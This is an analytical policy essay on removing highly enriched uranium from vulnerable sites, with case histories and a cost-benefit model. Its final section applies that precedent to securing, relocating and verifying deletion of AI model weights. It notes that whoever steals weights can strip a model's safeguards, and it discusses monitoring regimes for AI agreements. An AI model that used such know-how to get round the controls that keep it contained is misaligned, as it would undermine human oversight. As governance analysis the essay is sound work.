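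In August 2011, less than nine months after Belarus made the promise, the United States imposed new economic sanctions over Lukashenko's crackdown on his opponents, and Belarus suspended the deal. Its foreign ministry complained that sanctions were "contrary to the spirit of interaction and cooperation" (New York Times' *Belarus Suspends Pact to Give Up Enriched Uranium* (2011)). The Moscow Times' *Belarus Suspends Uranium Shipments* (2011) reports that Belarus promised to store the uranium securely. But it said it would ship the material only after Washington lifted the sanctions (Pomper's *Bringing Belarus Back to the Table* (2011)).

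If Washington had agreed to that, other governments would probably have concluded that holding HEU protects a country from sanctions. In 2015 Belarus, which had no nuclear weapons, still had enough enriched uranium to make one. But it could not take back the 85 kg that had already been shipped out. A donor who doubts that a holder's goodwill will last therefore has a good reason to ship whatever is ready instead of waiting for a complete deal.

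Libya changed its mind at a more dangerous moment, when the fuel was already packed. On 28 October 2009, it had signed an agreement with the United States to send its last 5.2 kg of HEU in spent fuel to Russia. On 20 November, the day before the aircraft was due, Libyan officials told the American and Russian teams to stop. The plane eventually arrived, waited, and left empty on 25 November.

U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libya Halts Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel Transfer* (2009), a leaked cable written that day, describes the fuel that remained at the Tajoura research centre. It was in seven five-ton casks with seals meant only for transport. American experts had seen one guard with a gun and did not know whether it was loaded. They asked the director to disable the loading crane so that intruders could not use it to lift the casks. They also warned that if the fuel stayed inside for three months,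 its heat might crack the casks and release radioactive material. Nobody had the equipment to unload the casks there.

The danger that someone would steal the fuel to make a bomb was smaller than the cable's tone suggests. Even if all 5.2 kg had been uranium-235, it would have been about a fifth of the amount the IAEA uses as its figure for one weapon. A radioactive leak was probably the greater worry. The visiting teams had made the fuel less safe to leave in place by packing it, and the Libyan leadership could use that to put pressure on Washington.

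Saif al-Islam al-Qadhafi, the Libyan leader's son, explained the decision to the American ambassador two days later. According to U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment from U.S* (2009), he said Libya was "fed up" with the slow improvement in relations. It had given up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 and expected military equipment, a nuclear medicine centre and economic agreements in return. He also complained that New York authorities had humiliated his father by not letting him visit the site of the 2001 attacks.

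His immediate request was only for a message to his father reaffirming America's commitment to the relationship. The ambassador said he would try to get one but would not tie the shipment to anything further. The casks left on 21 December, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2009 HEU shipment from Libya detailed* (2010). If a friendly message was enough to release them, the United States gave up very little, but the casks had spent a month under poor guard.

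### Syria discloses its uranium but keeps it

In July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about nuclear material left over from the rule of Bashar al-Assad, which ended in 2024. Under Assad, Syria had secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, visited the storage site in August and later said inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material.

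American officials initially described Syria's newly discovered nuclear material as yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors instead found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in finished fuel rods (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

The metal contains roughly 520 kg of uranium-235, but at a concentration of only 0.7%. A thief would have to carry off 3.5 tonnes of metal to get enough uranium-235 for one weapon, and would then need an enrichment plant. The danger is that a state could put the rods in a reactor and then extract plutonium from them, but Syria's only suitable reactor is in ruins.

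*Syria admits holding nuclear material, refuses handover* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Damascus had earlier planned to send the material abroad. But on 18 August the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said it "remains in Syrian national custody", according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). He also said Syria had the right to use it for peaceful purposes. Grossi did not press him. He said that removal was Syria's decision and that the IAEA needed to know where the material was "until the last gram." The agency installed cameras at the site.

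Syria's leaders had something to gain from being open. Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they were eager to settle matters inherited from Assad that could damage the country's standing. They could do that by declaring the uranium, without giving it up. Cameras and regular inspections are a reasonable way to protect natural uranium in a country with no working reactor to put it in. They would be much weaker protection for South Africa's HEU, which thieves could use without a reactor or an enrichment plant.

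### Is it fair to ask?

Many holders object that the countries asking for their HEU keep far more of their own. Abdul Samad Minty, for years South Africa's leading nuclear diplomat, told the Center for Public Integrity, "People who smoke can't tell someone else not to smoke." He considered the stocks of countries without nuclear weapons a minor threat compared with the big powers' thousands of weapons. According to IOL's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country*, South Africa's foreign minister, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, ruled out giving the country's uranium to anyone else to look after. Ukrainian officials asked why Washington was so concerned about Ukraine's small amount of HEU, which was under IAEA inspection, when Russia had much more and a history of nuclear smuggling.

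Gary Samore, who coordinated White House policy on weapons of mass destruction from 2009 to 2013, says he told Minty, "Nuclear disarmament is not going to happen." He added that the United States needed its weapons for its safety and would keep them.

This reply is candid but poor, because any government could say the same. Minty had made that point when asking what would stop another country from deciding that it too needed nuclear weapons for its security.

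Jon Wolfsthal, who later took charge of nonproliferation policy at the White House, gave a better answer. He said South Africa "has a crime problem" and was keeping material it did not need at a site that raiders had already entered. If thieves built a bomb from that uranium, US inconsistency would not make the bomb any less harmful. Minty's comparison also overlooks the difference between a warhead under military guard and uranium in a civilian research centre.

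The countries that Washington and its allies have asked to reduce their stocks of nuclear material include American allies such as Germany, Japan, Canada, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands. Several have agreed, including Japan and Canada. These requests do not support the private complaint of some South African officials that Washington thought Africans "cannot be trusted to keep nuclear materials."

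The objection is harder to answer for civilian HEU, because the United States and Russia still run research reactors on it. Donors can reply that some American reactors have no suitable LEU fuel yet, but a South African or Ukrainian scientist could once have said the same about an experiment. Potter and Nurick therefore recommended presenting each request as part of a worldwide effort to end the civilian use of HEU, including in the United States and Russia. They thought this would strengthen the American negotiators' position in Ukraine, where officials could reasonably ask why they should give up their HEU when Russia had not yet cleared any of its dozens of research sites.

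## The argument that removal is better than protection

South Africa kept its weapons uranium but let the United States pay for better security around it. American officials regarded securing material in place as second best to removing it. According to Time, Andrew Bieniawski, who ran GTRI, offered security upgrades when he could not persuade or pay a holder to give up its HEU.

In *Consolidation* (2012), Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell, then both at Harvard, argue that better security can lower the chance of theft from a building, but only removing the material can eliminate it. They did not want material removed from every site. In a 2008 paper that the U.S. Department of Energy plan quotes, Bunn and Andrew Newman proposed emptying the most vulnerable sites within four years and ensuring effective security "wherever material must remain".

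### Five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Thieves can still steal material that has guards.
2. Guarding costs money every year for as long as the material stays.
3. Removal ends both the risk and the expense at that site.
4. The receiving site is safer than the old one.
5. The journey adds little risk.

None of these five claims is about the cost of removal. Even if all of them are true, a donor could sensibly pay for guards instead where theft is very unlikely and removal is expensive.

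### Theft from guarded sites

A site's own employees are the people best placed to get past its guards. Bieniawski said that no amount of physical protection could deal with the "insider threat". Time reports that employees were behind every confirmed case of HEU trafficking in the previous 20 years. One was a Russian engineer who tried to sell 1.5 kg at a railway station in Podolsk in 1992.

These thefts are good evidence that guards can fail, but weaker evidence for emptying research reactors. Bunn and Harrell note that almost all the known thefts involved bulk material such as powder, and that nobody noticed it was missing until the authorities seized it. Reactor fuel mostly comes in separate pieces that staff can count. The thefts are therefore stronger evidence of risk at fuel factories and processing plants than at the reactors where GTRI did most of its work.

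### What guarding costs, and who pays

The cost of guarding nuclear material depends heavily on national rules. In 2006 Bunn visited a Japanese reactor that ran on LEU but also had more than 8 kg of plutonium, left over from experiments that never got funding. In the United States, guarding that plutonium would have cost millions of dollars a year. In Japan, guarding it cost so little that nobody had bothered to move the plutonium to a larger store on the same site. A manager at a Russian shipbuilding institute told Bunn that giving up its HEU would save "zero" on security, because Russian rules required the same guards for a reactor running on LEU.

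Removal therefore saves money on guards only where the rules require more guarding for highly enriched uranium than for low-enriched uranium. The saving goes to whoever pays the guards, usually the holder of the material. At many Russian sites, the interior ministry largely paid for the troops, so the operator had little to gain.

Strict security rules can lead to removal. In the late 1970s the United States began requiring its own sites to defend against a specified threat, and the number of American facilities using HEU and plutonium fell sharply. Bunn and Harrell want other countries to adopt strict rules partly for this reason. But the rules have this effect only if the operator has to bear the cost of meeting them, and the institute in Kharkiv had foreign help.

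### Whether the risk ends or moves

The risk at a site ends only when all the material is gone. It took eleven shipments over a decade to clear more than 700 kg of highly enriched uranium from Poland's Maria reactor, according to NTI's *Poland HEU Removal*. The reactor needed guards throughout, and each shipment put more uranium in transit.

Emptying one site may also send thieves to another. Bunn and Harrell expect terrorists to get their material wherever they think it is easiest. If so, a group that finds one reactor empty will try the next easiest, and the world's total risk falls by less than the risk at the first site. Better locks at one site have the same drawback. Each removal helps more when fewer easy targets remain, so clearing all the weak sites reduces risk by more than the sum of the reductions from clearing each one alone.

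The claim that the receiving site is safer is partly an assumption. Bunn and Harrell say that removal lowers the total risk "if the transport and the destination site are both well-secured". In July 2012, four months after they published, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 in Tennessee and reached the outside wall of its main uranium store. They could not have taken the uranium, but they exposed serious failures at a site that was supposed to be among the best guarded in the world.

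There was more reason to worry about Russia. Bunn and Harrell listed its storage sites among the world's priorities for consolidation. *Russian-Origin HEU Removed from Poland* (Fletcher and Jacobson, 2014) reports that 53 kg of Polish HEU went to an undisclosed Russian facility in September 2014, despite the crisis over Ukraine. Three months later Russia refused most further American help with security.

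However, removal can still be better when the receiving site has mediocre security, as long as the new material does little to raise the chance of a theft there. A thief who could rob a Russian store would find plenty to steal with or without the Polish fuel. The extra risk comes mainly from processing. To dilute the uranium, workers have to dissolve it or turn it into powder or gas, and bulk material is easier for an employee to steal.

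Removal also concentrates material, so one failure could expose more of it. Bunn and Harrell reply that the number of sites matters more than the quantity at each. In their view, a site with 100 tons of plutonium is not dramatically more dangerous than a site with one ton, because a single bomb would be a catastrophe in either case.

This is a good reply if the worry is a gang stealing enough material for one bomb. It is less convincing if a government loses control, as seemed possible when the Soviet Union collapsed, because thieves could then empty a large store. But removals added very little to that danger. The roughly 1,260 kg sent to Russia between 2009 and 2013 increased its stock by about 0.2%.

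### Moving uranium after an earthquake

Bunn and Harrell acknowledge that nuclear material is most vulnerable to violent attack during transport, when it lacks the walls and alarms of a fixed site. They argue that this risk is brief, while material left in storage remains at risk for years.

A removal from Chile was an unusually hard test of this. In April 2009 American and Chilean officials began planning to remove fuel of British and French origin and agreed to finish within a year, according to a leaked American cable, CIPER's *Cable 208394, Esfuerzos de la iniciativa para reducir la amenaza global*. By late February 2010 a team had about 18 kg of HEU ready to leave two sites near Santiago. On 27 February one of the strongest earthquakes ever recorded struck the country.

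A Time reporter was with the team. The earthquake cut power and telephone lines, closed roads and set off looting. The head of Chile's nuclear agency had to drive to one of the sites to check whether the uranium was safe. A tsunami had destroyed the port the team meant to use, so they switched to Valparaíso, 80 km to the north. The convoy set out on the evening of 2 March, moments after another strong aftershock.

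At the dock, about a dozen workers moved freely among the containers, and somebody stole two of the three bottles of champagne that Bieniawski had brought for the celebration. Then a crane malfunctioned and left a container of uranium swinging above the deck. The team had divided the load between two ships so that neither would carry enough for a bomb. Both reached the United States, where the fresh fuel went to Y-12 and the spent fuel to the Savannah River Site, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *All HEU removed from Chile* (2010).

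The missing champagne suggests that control of the dock was loose. But the earthquake would have been a problem for stored fuel too, because the police who would have responded to a break-in were dealing with looters. The move was dangerous for a few days, whereas fuel left in Chile would have faced every later earthquake.

The wider record is reassuring but small. GAO lists 56 batches of material that GTRI removed between April 2009 and December 2013, and it mentions no thefts. If each batch had a 5% risk of theft, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the 56 would be stolen. The lack of reported thefts therefore rules out a very high risk, but it doesn't show that the risk was tiny.

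### Why the cost figures are hard to compare

During the Obama effort, GTRI's removals and disposals of 1,616 kg of material cost $531 million, or about $329,000 per kilogram. A separate Department of Energy programme upgraded 32 Russian buildings for about $33 million, or about $1 million each. The two figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that protection is far cheaper.

The removal cost is given per kilogram and the upgrade cost per building, and GAO does not say how much material the buildings held. If a building held 3 kg, upgrading it cost about as much as removing the material would have. If it held a tonne, the upgrade cost about $1,000 per kilogram, less than a three-hundredth of the price of removal.

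The $33 million also leaves out most of what keeps an upgrade working. GAO put another $1,024 million of the programme's spending under "other", including training, maintenance and systems for tracking material. The Department of Energy objected that this could mislead readers, and GAO replied that its audit covered only the work of securing sites. The department was right as far as comparing costs is concerned, because alarms fail without maintenance and trained staff. If all the other spending had gone to those 32 buildings, they would have cost about $33 million each. Much of it went elsewhere, so the true cost per building is between $1 million and $33 million.

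The removal figure has gaps too. It covers a little dilution on site, and it probably leaves out what high-income holders paid themselves.

Protection and removal were also used in cases that differed from the start. Russia was not going to send its uranium abroad, while removals took place where the holder had agreed to them. Donors seldom had a choice between protecting and removing the same uranium, so the average costs don't show what the other method would have cost in each case.

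Removal was also getting more expensive. GTRI planned to spend $517 million from 2014 to 2019 to remove 1,029 kg, or about $502,000 per kilogram. GTRI may have already removed the cheaper stocks, though GAO does not give a reason for the increase.

### When removal pays for itself

A simple model shows how the costs and risks fit together. Removal pays if:

removal cost < upgrade cost + (yearly guarding cost + yearly theft probability × loss) ÷ discount rate

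Dividing a yearly amount that continues forever by the discount rate gives its value today. At 5%, for example, $50,000 a year is worth $1 million now. The theft probability is the risk that remains after the upgrade. The loss is the average damage from a successful theft, including thefts that never lead to a bomb. If one theft in ten led to an explosion that cost $1 trillion, the average loss would be $100 billion.

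Take an imaginary reactor with 20 kg of HEU. At GTRI's average price, removal would cost the donor about $6.6 million. An upgrade would cost about $0.44 million, the average for the 18 foreign reactors in GAO's 2009 audit. Suppose that the holder pays the guards, the discount rate is 5% and the loss is $100 billion. Then the break-even point is:

- ($6.6 million − $0.44 million) × 0.05 = $308,000 a year
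- $308,000 ÷ $100 billion = about 3 in a million a year

Removal is worthwhile if the upgraded reactor's annual chance of losing its uranium would still be above about three in a million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the worked case | Break-even theft probability, per million per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.1 |
| Loss of $10 billion | 31 |
| Loss of $1 trillion | 0.3 |
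| Discount rate of 3% | 1.8 |
| Discount rate of 10% | 6.2 |
| Removal costs $10 million, at the average planned for 2014 to 2019 | 4.8 |
| Upgrade costs $1.5 million, as planned for the last four reactors in the 2009 audit | 2.5 |
| Donor pays $200,000 a year for guards | 1.1 |
| The uranium needs guarding for only ten years | 8.0 |

The size of the loss matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Bunn and Harrell estimate that a simple gun-type bomb needs at least 50 kg of HEU. A more difficult implosion bomb would need roughly 18 kg. Thieves with 20 kg would therefore have to build the harder kind or steal more elsewhere, which makes a lower estimate of the loss more plausible. If the donor would otherwise have to spend more than $308,000 a year on guards, removal saves money even with no risk of theft.

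A theft risk of three in a million a year is far too small to measure. About 165 research reactors were using HEU in 2009. If each had run that risk, there would have been one theft about every 2,000 years on average. A few decades without a known theft from an upgraded reactor therefore give a donor very little evidence about whether a site's risk is above or below that level.

This may be why people who disagree about the danger can agree on removal. In 2010 Graham Allison of Harvard thought it more likely than not that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb in an American city by 2014. John Mueller of Ohio State University thought such estimates were greatly exaggerated. But he also supported getting rid of HEU, telling Time, "There's no point having the stuff hanging around for no reason."

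The model can also include the risk of the journey. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent yearly risk counts as much as a one-time risk twenty times as large. If the upgraded reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of theft each year, removal would still be worth paying for unless the journey carried a risk of more than about one in 500. For a donor who also doubts the receiving site, the right yearly figure is the old site's risk minus the risk that the material adds at its destination.

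The choice is harder for a donor with a limited budget, because the $6.6 million that one removal costs would pay for 15 average upgrades. If 15 reactors were equally risky and an upgrade halved the risk at each, upgrading them all would reduce the total risk seven and a half times as much as removing the material from one. Even if the upgrades stopped working after ten years, they would still reduce it nearly three times as much. Removal is the better first purchase only if one site is much more dangerous than the others, or if upgrades reduce the risk by much less than half. The calculation supports what NNSA did in Greece, Portugal and Romania, where it upgraded security quickly and removed the HEU later.

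### Opposition near the receiving sites

Removal moves a burden to people who did not ask for it. SRS Watch, a watchdog group near the Savannah River Site, objected in *"Special Nuclear Materials" Shipped from Europe to Charleston, South Carolina* (2014) to two secret shipments that it believed contained HEU and plutonium, and asked how the government would dispose of any plutonium. Exchange Monitor (2017) reported that anti-nuclear groups were fighting the Department of Energy in court that January over HEU shipments to the same site, and that environmentalists in North Carolina wanted their governor to oppose the shipments.

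The opponents did not stop the programme. A court had ruled by mid-February 2017. According to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, Canada finished sending spent HEU from two research reactors to Savannah River in 2019, a year ahead of schedule. These shipments were the largest removal of used fuel to the United States under the programme.

The question about plutonium was still fair. HEU can become ordinary reactor fuel, but no equally simple process makes plutonium useless for bombs, so it may stay at the site for decades. Officials can correctly reply that each shipment adds little to what the site already has, but they could say the same of every later shipment. Secrecy makes the dispute worse. Announcing dates and routes would help thieves, but residents cannot object in time to a shipment they have not heard about. Public reviews of the overall policy that leave out the dates are a reasonable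 compromise.

### Easy stocks and dangerous ones

Removal depends on consent, so it may draw money and attention to holders who are glad to cooperate, as Chile was. Fernando López of Chile's nuclear agency said, "We are happy to see it go" (Arab News, *Chile gives US weapons-grade uranium*, 2010). Chile was also a stable democracy, and its uranium stock was below the IAEA's figure for one weapon. The American ambassador still saw a danger, because gangs already smuggled Bolivian cocaine through Chilean ports.

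According to GAO's list, about a sixth of what GTRI removed between 2009 and 2013 came from Western Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan, including 119 kg of fresh HEU from a fuel factory in France. None of these places is an obvious first choice for terrorists, though some had a lot of material.

GTRI tried to rank stocks by danger. It looked first at how useful the material would be for a bomb, and then at the site's security and location and the threat in the country. But it had trouble removing many of the stocks it ranked highest.

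Bunn and Harrell defend taking some easy stocks first. They want donors to get the most risk reduction for their money and political effort, and see no sense in "beating against brick walls". A medium-risk stock may deserve higher priority if its owner is eager to part with it. This is sound as long as officials keep working on the difficult cases. A target in kilograms gives them little reason to, because a kilogram from a guarded French factory counts as much as one from a neglected institute. GAO's recommendation that the department finish ranking the remaining stocks was a sensible remedy.

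### The conditions for removal

Donors generally chose removal when five conditions held. The table gives a case where each was missing and what happened instead.

| Condition | Where it was missing | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| The holder agreed, usually because it had no use for the material or got something it wanted more | South Africa's weapons uranium | The United States paid for better security |
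| A secure site abroad was willing and legally able to take the material | Plutonium at Degelen Mountain | Kazakh crews sealed it in concrete |
| The stock was small enough to pack and ship under guard | Russia's hundreds of tonnes of HEU | Russia diluted part of it, and donors upgraded buildings |
| The holder would not need more | Belgium's BR2 reactor | The United States kept supplying HEU while engineers worked on a new fuel |
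| The donor doubted that protection would last | American HEU in countries with strong security | Much of it stayed where it was |

The first three conditions make a removal possible. The fourth keeps new material from replacing what was removed, and the fifth gives the donor a reason to pay. The fifth was the most flexible. For example, the Chilean fuel qualified even though the 2007 policy for gap material, read strictly, makes removal a last resort.

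The 2026 removal from Venezuela also had more to do with opportunity than with the danger of theft. At GTRI's average price, removing 13.5 kg would cost about $4.4 million. The uranium was only a tenth of what a weapon needs, so suppose a theft would cost $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Removal would be worth its cost only if the yearly risk of theft was above about one in 5,000. The opportunity was political, since officials drew up the plan after relations between Washington and Caracas had begun to return to normal, according to The Aviationist's *Highly Enriched Uranium Removed from Venezuela* (2026).

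## Moving AI model weights to safer sites: does the precedent apply?

The ship that left Puerto Cabello in 2026 took the uranium on board out of Venezuela. Model weights are files, and sending a file abroad leaves the original in place until somebody deletes it. The case for removal therefore has to be tested again for weights.

### What a thief would get

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Developers set these weights by training the model, which can take months on thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. A thief who copies the weights can therefore use the model without paying to train it, much as a thief who steals HEU avoids building an enrichment plant.

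The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that runs a model for its customers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and adapt the model for harmful work. They worry most about terrorists seeking help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure.

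Model weights are only loosely comparable to HEU. Many models would be little help to a terrorist, and even a dangerous one would not supply the laboratory or the materials. Weights also have no standard threshold like the IAEA's 25 kg for HEU. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it.

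Weights are also much easier to carry than uranium. The largest models have a trillion or more weights. At two bytes each, a trillion take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

A theft may also go unnoticed, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. At Degelen Mountain, Russian scientists could compare a new survey with an old inventory and conclude that nobody had taken plutonium. An inventory of weights would look the same before and after a theft, so the owner has to rely on records of who opened or copied the file.

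### Relocation and three similar arrangements

Relocation of weights means moving a model's weights to a more secure site and deleting the copies left at the original one. People also discuss three other arrangements that are easy to confuse with it:

- **Storage limits.** The developer keeps the weights at a few approved sites from the start of training, so nobody has to collect scattered copies later.
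- **Chip consolidation.** Owners move AI chips into fewer buildings, where inspectors can watch them. The weights need not move.
- **Hosted access.** The developer runs the model on computers it controls. Customers send questions over a network and receive answers, but never the weights.

| Arrangement | What moves | What the holder or user keeps | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation of weights | An existing file | Nothing, if it deletes every copy | Removal |
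| Storage limits | Nothing | The file, at approved sites only | Never sending HEU to weakly guarded sites |
| Chip consolidation | Chips | Ownership and remote use of the chips | Gathering centrifuges at inspected plants |
| Hosted access | Questions and answers | Use of the model | Conversion of a reactor |

The table compares chips with centrifuges because chips can produce new weights. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare them with enriched uranium, because chips are scarce, physical and possible to track. They want the United States to encourage China to safeguard its AI chips, much as the Nunn-Lugar programme helped Russia secure its nuclear material. Their comparison works for counting and guarding chips, since a chip, like a fuel rod, can be in only one place.

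### What has been proposed

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest keeping a model's weights at "a small number of physical locations", such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others. The main purpose of this storage limit is to help governments check that other countries are keeping an AI agreement. Inspectors can monitor everything a model does only if they know where every copy is running. Each site would need extremely strong security, and other governments would have to be able to verify that insiders could not take the weights out.

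The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 deals mainly with chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building an AI much more capable than people. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to gather its larger groups of chips into declared facilities, with the threshold set at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership, if they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller groups above that threshold might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

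The draft would not reduce the number of copies of model weights. For training runs above a certain size, the coalition's technical staff could ask for copies of the model, including the finished version. That would help them check what the model could do, but it would also add another place it could be stolen from.

The US government briefly regulated where companies could store weights. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights, and set security conditions for storing them in riskier countries. The regulation's text, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, extended the controls to some weights produced outside the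 United States.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the department announced plans to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 12 May 2026, GAO decided that the department's policy of not enforcing the rule could not formally take effect until the department submitted the policy to Congress. However, GAO cannot force the department to enforce the rule, and no replacement had appeared by early June, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

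Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together. The computers would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Existing corporate projects would eventually join. Their weights would then be at fewer sites, though mainly because the partners would train new models at the shared sites rather than move existing weights to them.

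None of these plans centres on a donor paying a foreign developer to hand over its weights and delete the originals. The closest suggestions concern chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering tax breaks or help with infrastructure to universities and small companies that put their chips in large data centres. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the American government might have to compensate owners whose chips it took. In both cases, the owner's own government would provide the money, whereas the United States paid to remove uranium from other countries.

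### Copies and the proof of deletion

A team that removes uranium can weigh it, measure its enrichment and seal it in drums. If the weight matches the holder's records, the team has good evidence that little remains. Even if the records are wrong, as they were at Ulba, shipping uranium to Tennessee reduces the amount left in Kazakhstan.

None of this works for weights. A developer normally has backups and versions saved at intervals during training. Cloud companies or outside testers may have copies too. An inspector who watches technicians destroy a set of drives can confirm that those drives are gone, but not that nobody copied the weights beforehand.

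Chips are much easier to account for than model weights. Factories produce a known number of chips, each individually identifiable, so inspectors can notice when one is missing. There is no such count for copies of a file, and a perfect copy looks the same as the original. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, broken or surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

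How much it matters to prove that no copies remain depends on whom the donor fears. If the donor fears thieves and the developer wants to cooperate, the developer has no reason to hide a copy. The main problem is then a forgotten backup, and a careful search would help. Deleting nine of ten copies would leave a thief fewer places to look, even if nobody could prove that the tenth was the last.

If the donor fears the developer or its government, an unverifiable promise to delete the weights is worth very little. Interviews and whistleblower protections may reveal a hidden copy, and Scher and Thiergart think such methods are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. But they work only if somebody knows about the copy and is willing to talk.

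Encryption may offer a partial solution. If a developer has always stored its weights encrypted and keeps the only keys in secure hardware, destroying the keys makes every encrypted copy useless at once. The developer has to set this up before anyone handles an unprotected version. A donor who arrives later would again have to trust the developer's account of the file's history.

GAO refused to credit GTRI for Japanese uranium because GTRI could not show when the uranium had been diluted. A programme that paid for model weights to be deleted would often have weaker evidence than GTRI had, so the number of deletions would be a poor measure of its success.

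### Spare fuel and a company's main product

Kazakhstan had no use for its submarine fuel, and Georgia's reactor had been shut for a decade. The weights of a leading AI model, by contrast, are often the developer's most valuable product. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described its Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A developer that gave up its only copy of such a model would need at least the right to keep selling access to it.

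Compensating the owners of model weights would be difficult. Yugoslavia accepted $700,000 for its fresh highly enriched uranium, but Belfield estimates that buying the leading AI companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars. He expects strong legal and political opposition to taking them without paying. A donor might pay only to move the weights and leave the companies with their owners, but it would still have to compensate the owners for the risk of losing control of the weights.

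A developer may be more willing to give up an old model that it no longer sells, since the model would cost little to move and might have no commercial value. But others may already have published equally capable models, in which case removing the old one would do little good. A programme that counted the models it moved could appear productive even if most of them were of this kind.

The closest match to the uranium at Ulba would be a dangerous model that its developer didn't want. A company might train a model, find it too dangerous to sell, and lack the money to guard it. Or it might go bankrupt while employees still had access to the files. A government could then sensibly pay to have the weights stored securely or destroyed. It would have to act quickly, before unpaid staff could leave with copies.

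### Making the weights again

Most countries that gave up HEU, such as Kazakhstan, had no enrichment plant, so they could not replace it. An AI developer that deletes its weights is more like Iran, which could enrich its own uranium, because the developer still has the training data, the software, the chips and people who know how to use them.

Training a replacement also gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year, while the computing that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold. Together, these imply:

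3 × 1.3 = 3.9-fold cheaper each year

If a model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable one would cost about $26 million a year later and $6.6 million after two years. These estimates are from 2024 and the rate may have changed, but a developer would rarely need the full original budget to replace a model it had surrendered.

Relocation alone therefore can't stop a developer or government that wants to keep using the model. Donors would also have to limit the chips available to it, which is why proposals to restrain governments focus on chips. Relocation might still protect against theft, but only if the developer also moved the weights of each replacement model.

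That is a serious limitation, because leading developers continually train new models, much as the BR2 reactor keeps needing new fuel. A storage limit is more useful to such developers than relocation because it covers every new model from the start.

### A danger that fades

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so highly enriched uranium that a thief could use today will still be usable in a century. Model weights also stay usable, but the advantage they give a thief may shrink quickly as others build equally capable models.

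*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling about 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that prices may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on an ordinary gaming graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less.

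The model in the last section assumed that a yearly risk would continue forever, and divided it by the discount rate to find its value today. If the danger falls by a factor of f each year, the calculation becomes:

value today = current yearly expected loss ÷ (discount rate + ln f)

With a discount rate of 5%, it gives these results:

| How fast the extra danger falls | Value today of ending a risk of $1 million a year |
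|---|---|
| It does not fall, as with uranium | $20 million |
| 2-fold a year | $1.3 million |
| 3.9-fold a year, like the cost of training | $0.7 million |
| 10-fold a year, as the price of running a model may be falling | $0.4 million |

If the danger from stolen model weights falls 10-fold a year, ending the risk of theft is worth about one fiftieth as much as ending the same risk from uranium. Even if the danger only halves each year, ending the risk is worth about one fifteenth as much. To justify spending the same amount on weights, a donor would have to believe that their theft was far more likely than theft of uranium, or far more harmful.

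The extra danger from a stolen model may fall more slowly than the price of running one, at least for the most dangerous abilities. If a model can help design a biological weapon, cheaper competitors reduce a terrorist's need to steal it, but they don't make the weapon less deadly. And if no one releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the stolen one remains attractive.

Speed matters in any case. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American developers stopped work, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Fourteen months passed between Vitalii Mette's first approach to the American embassy and the flight from Kazakhstan. If a negotiation over a leading model took that long, competitors could overtake the model before it ended. During the negotiation, the developer would have to protect the model where it was.

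### A safer site that the developer trusts

The transfer should be the easiest part of the move. Uranium needed snipers, decoy convoys and aircraft, but a developer can encrypt weights before sending them, so a thief who intercepts the file without the key gets nothing useful. Nobody would have to drive the weights over icy roads either, though there would be two working copies for a short time.

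A much safer site is harder to find for model weights than it was for the Kazakh uranium. Y-12 could keep the uranium locked up, but a model in commercial use has to run on many chips and answer people all over the world. An offline vault would make a model unusable, so it would suit only a model that nobody needed.

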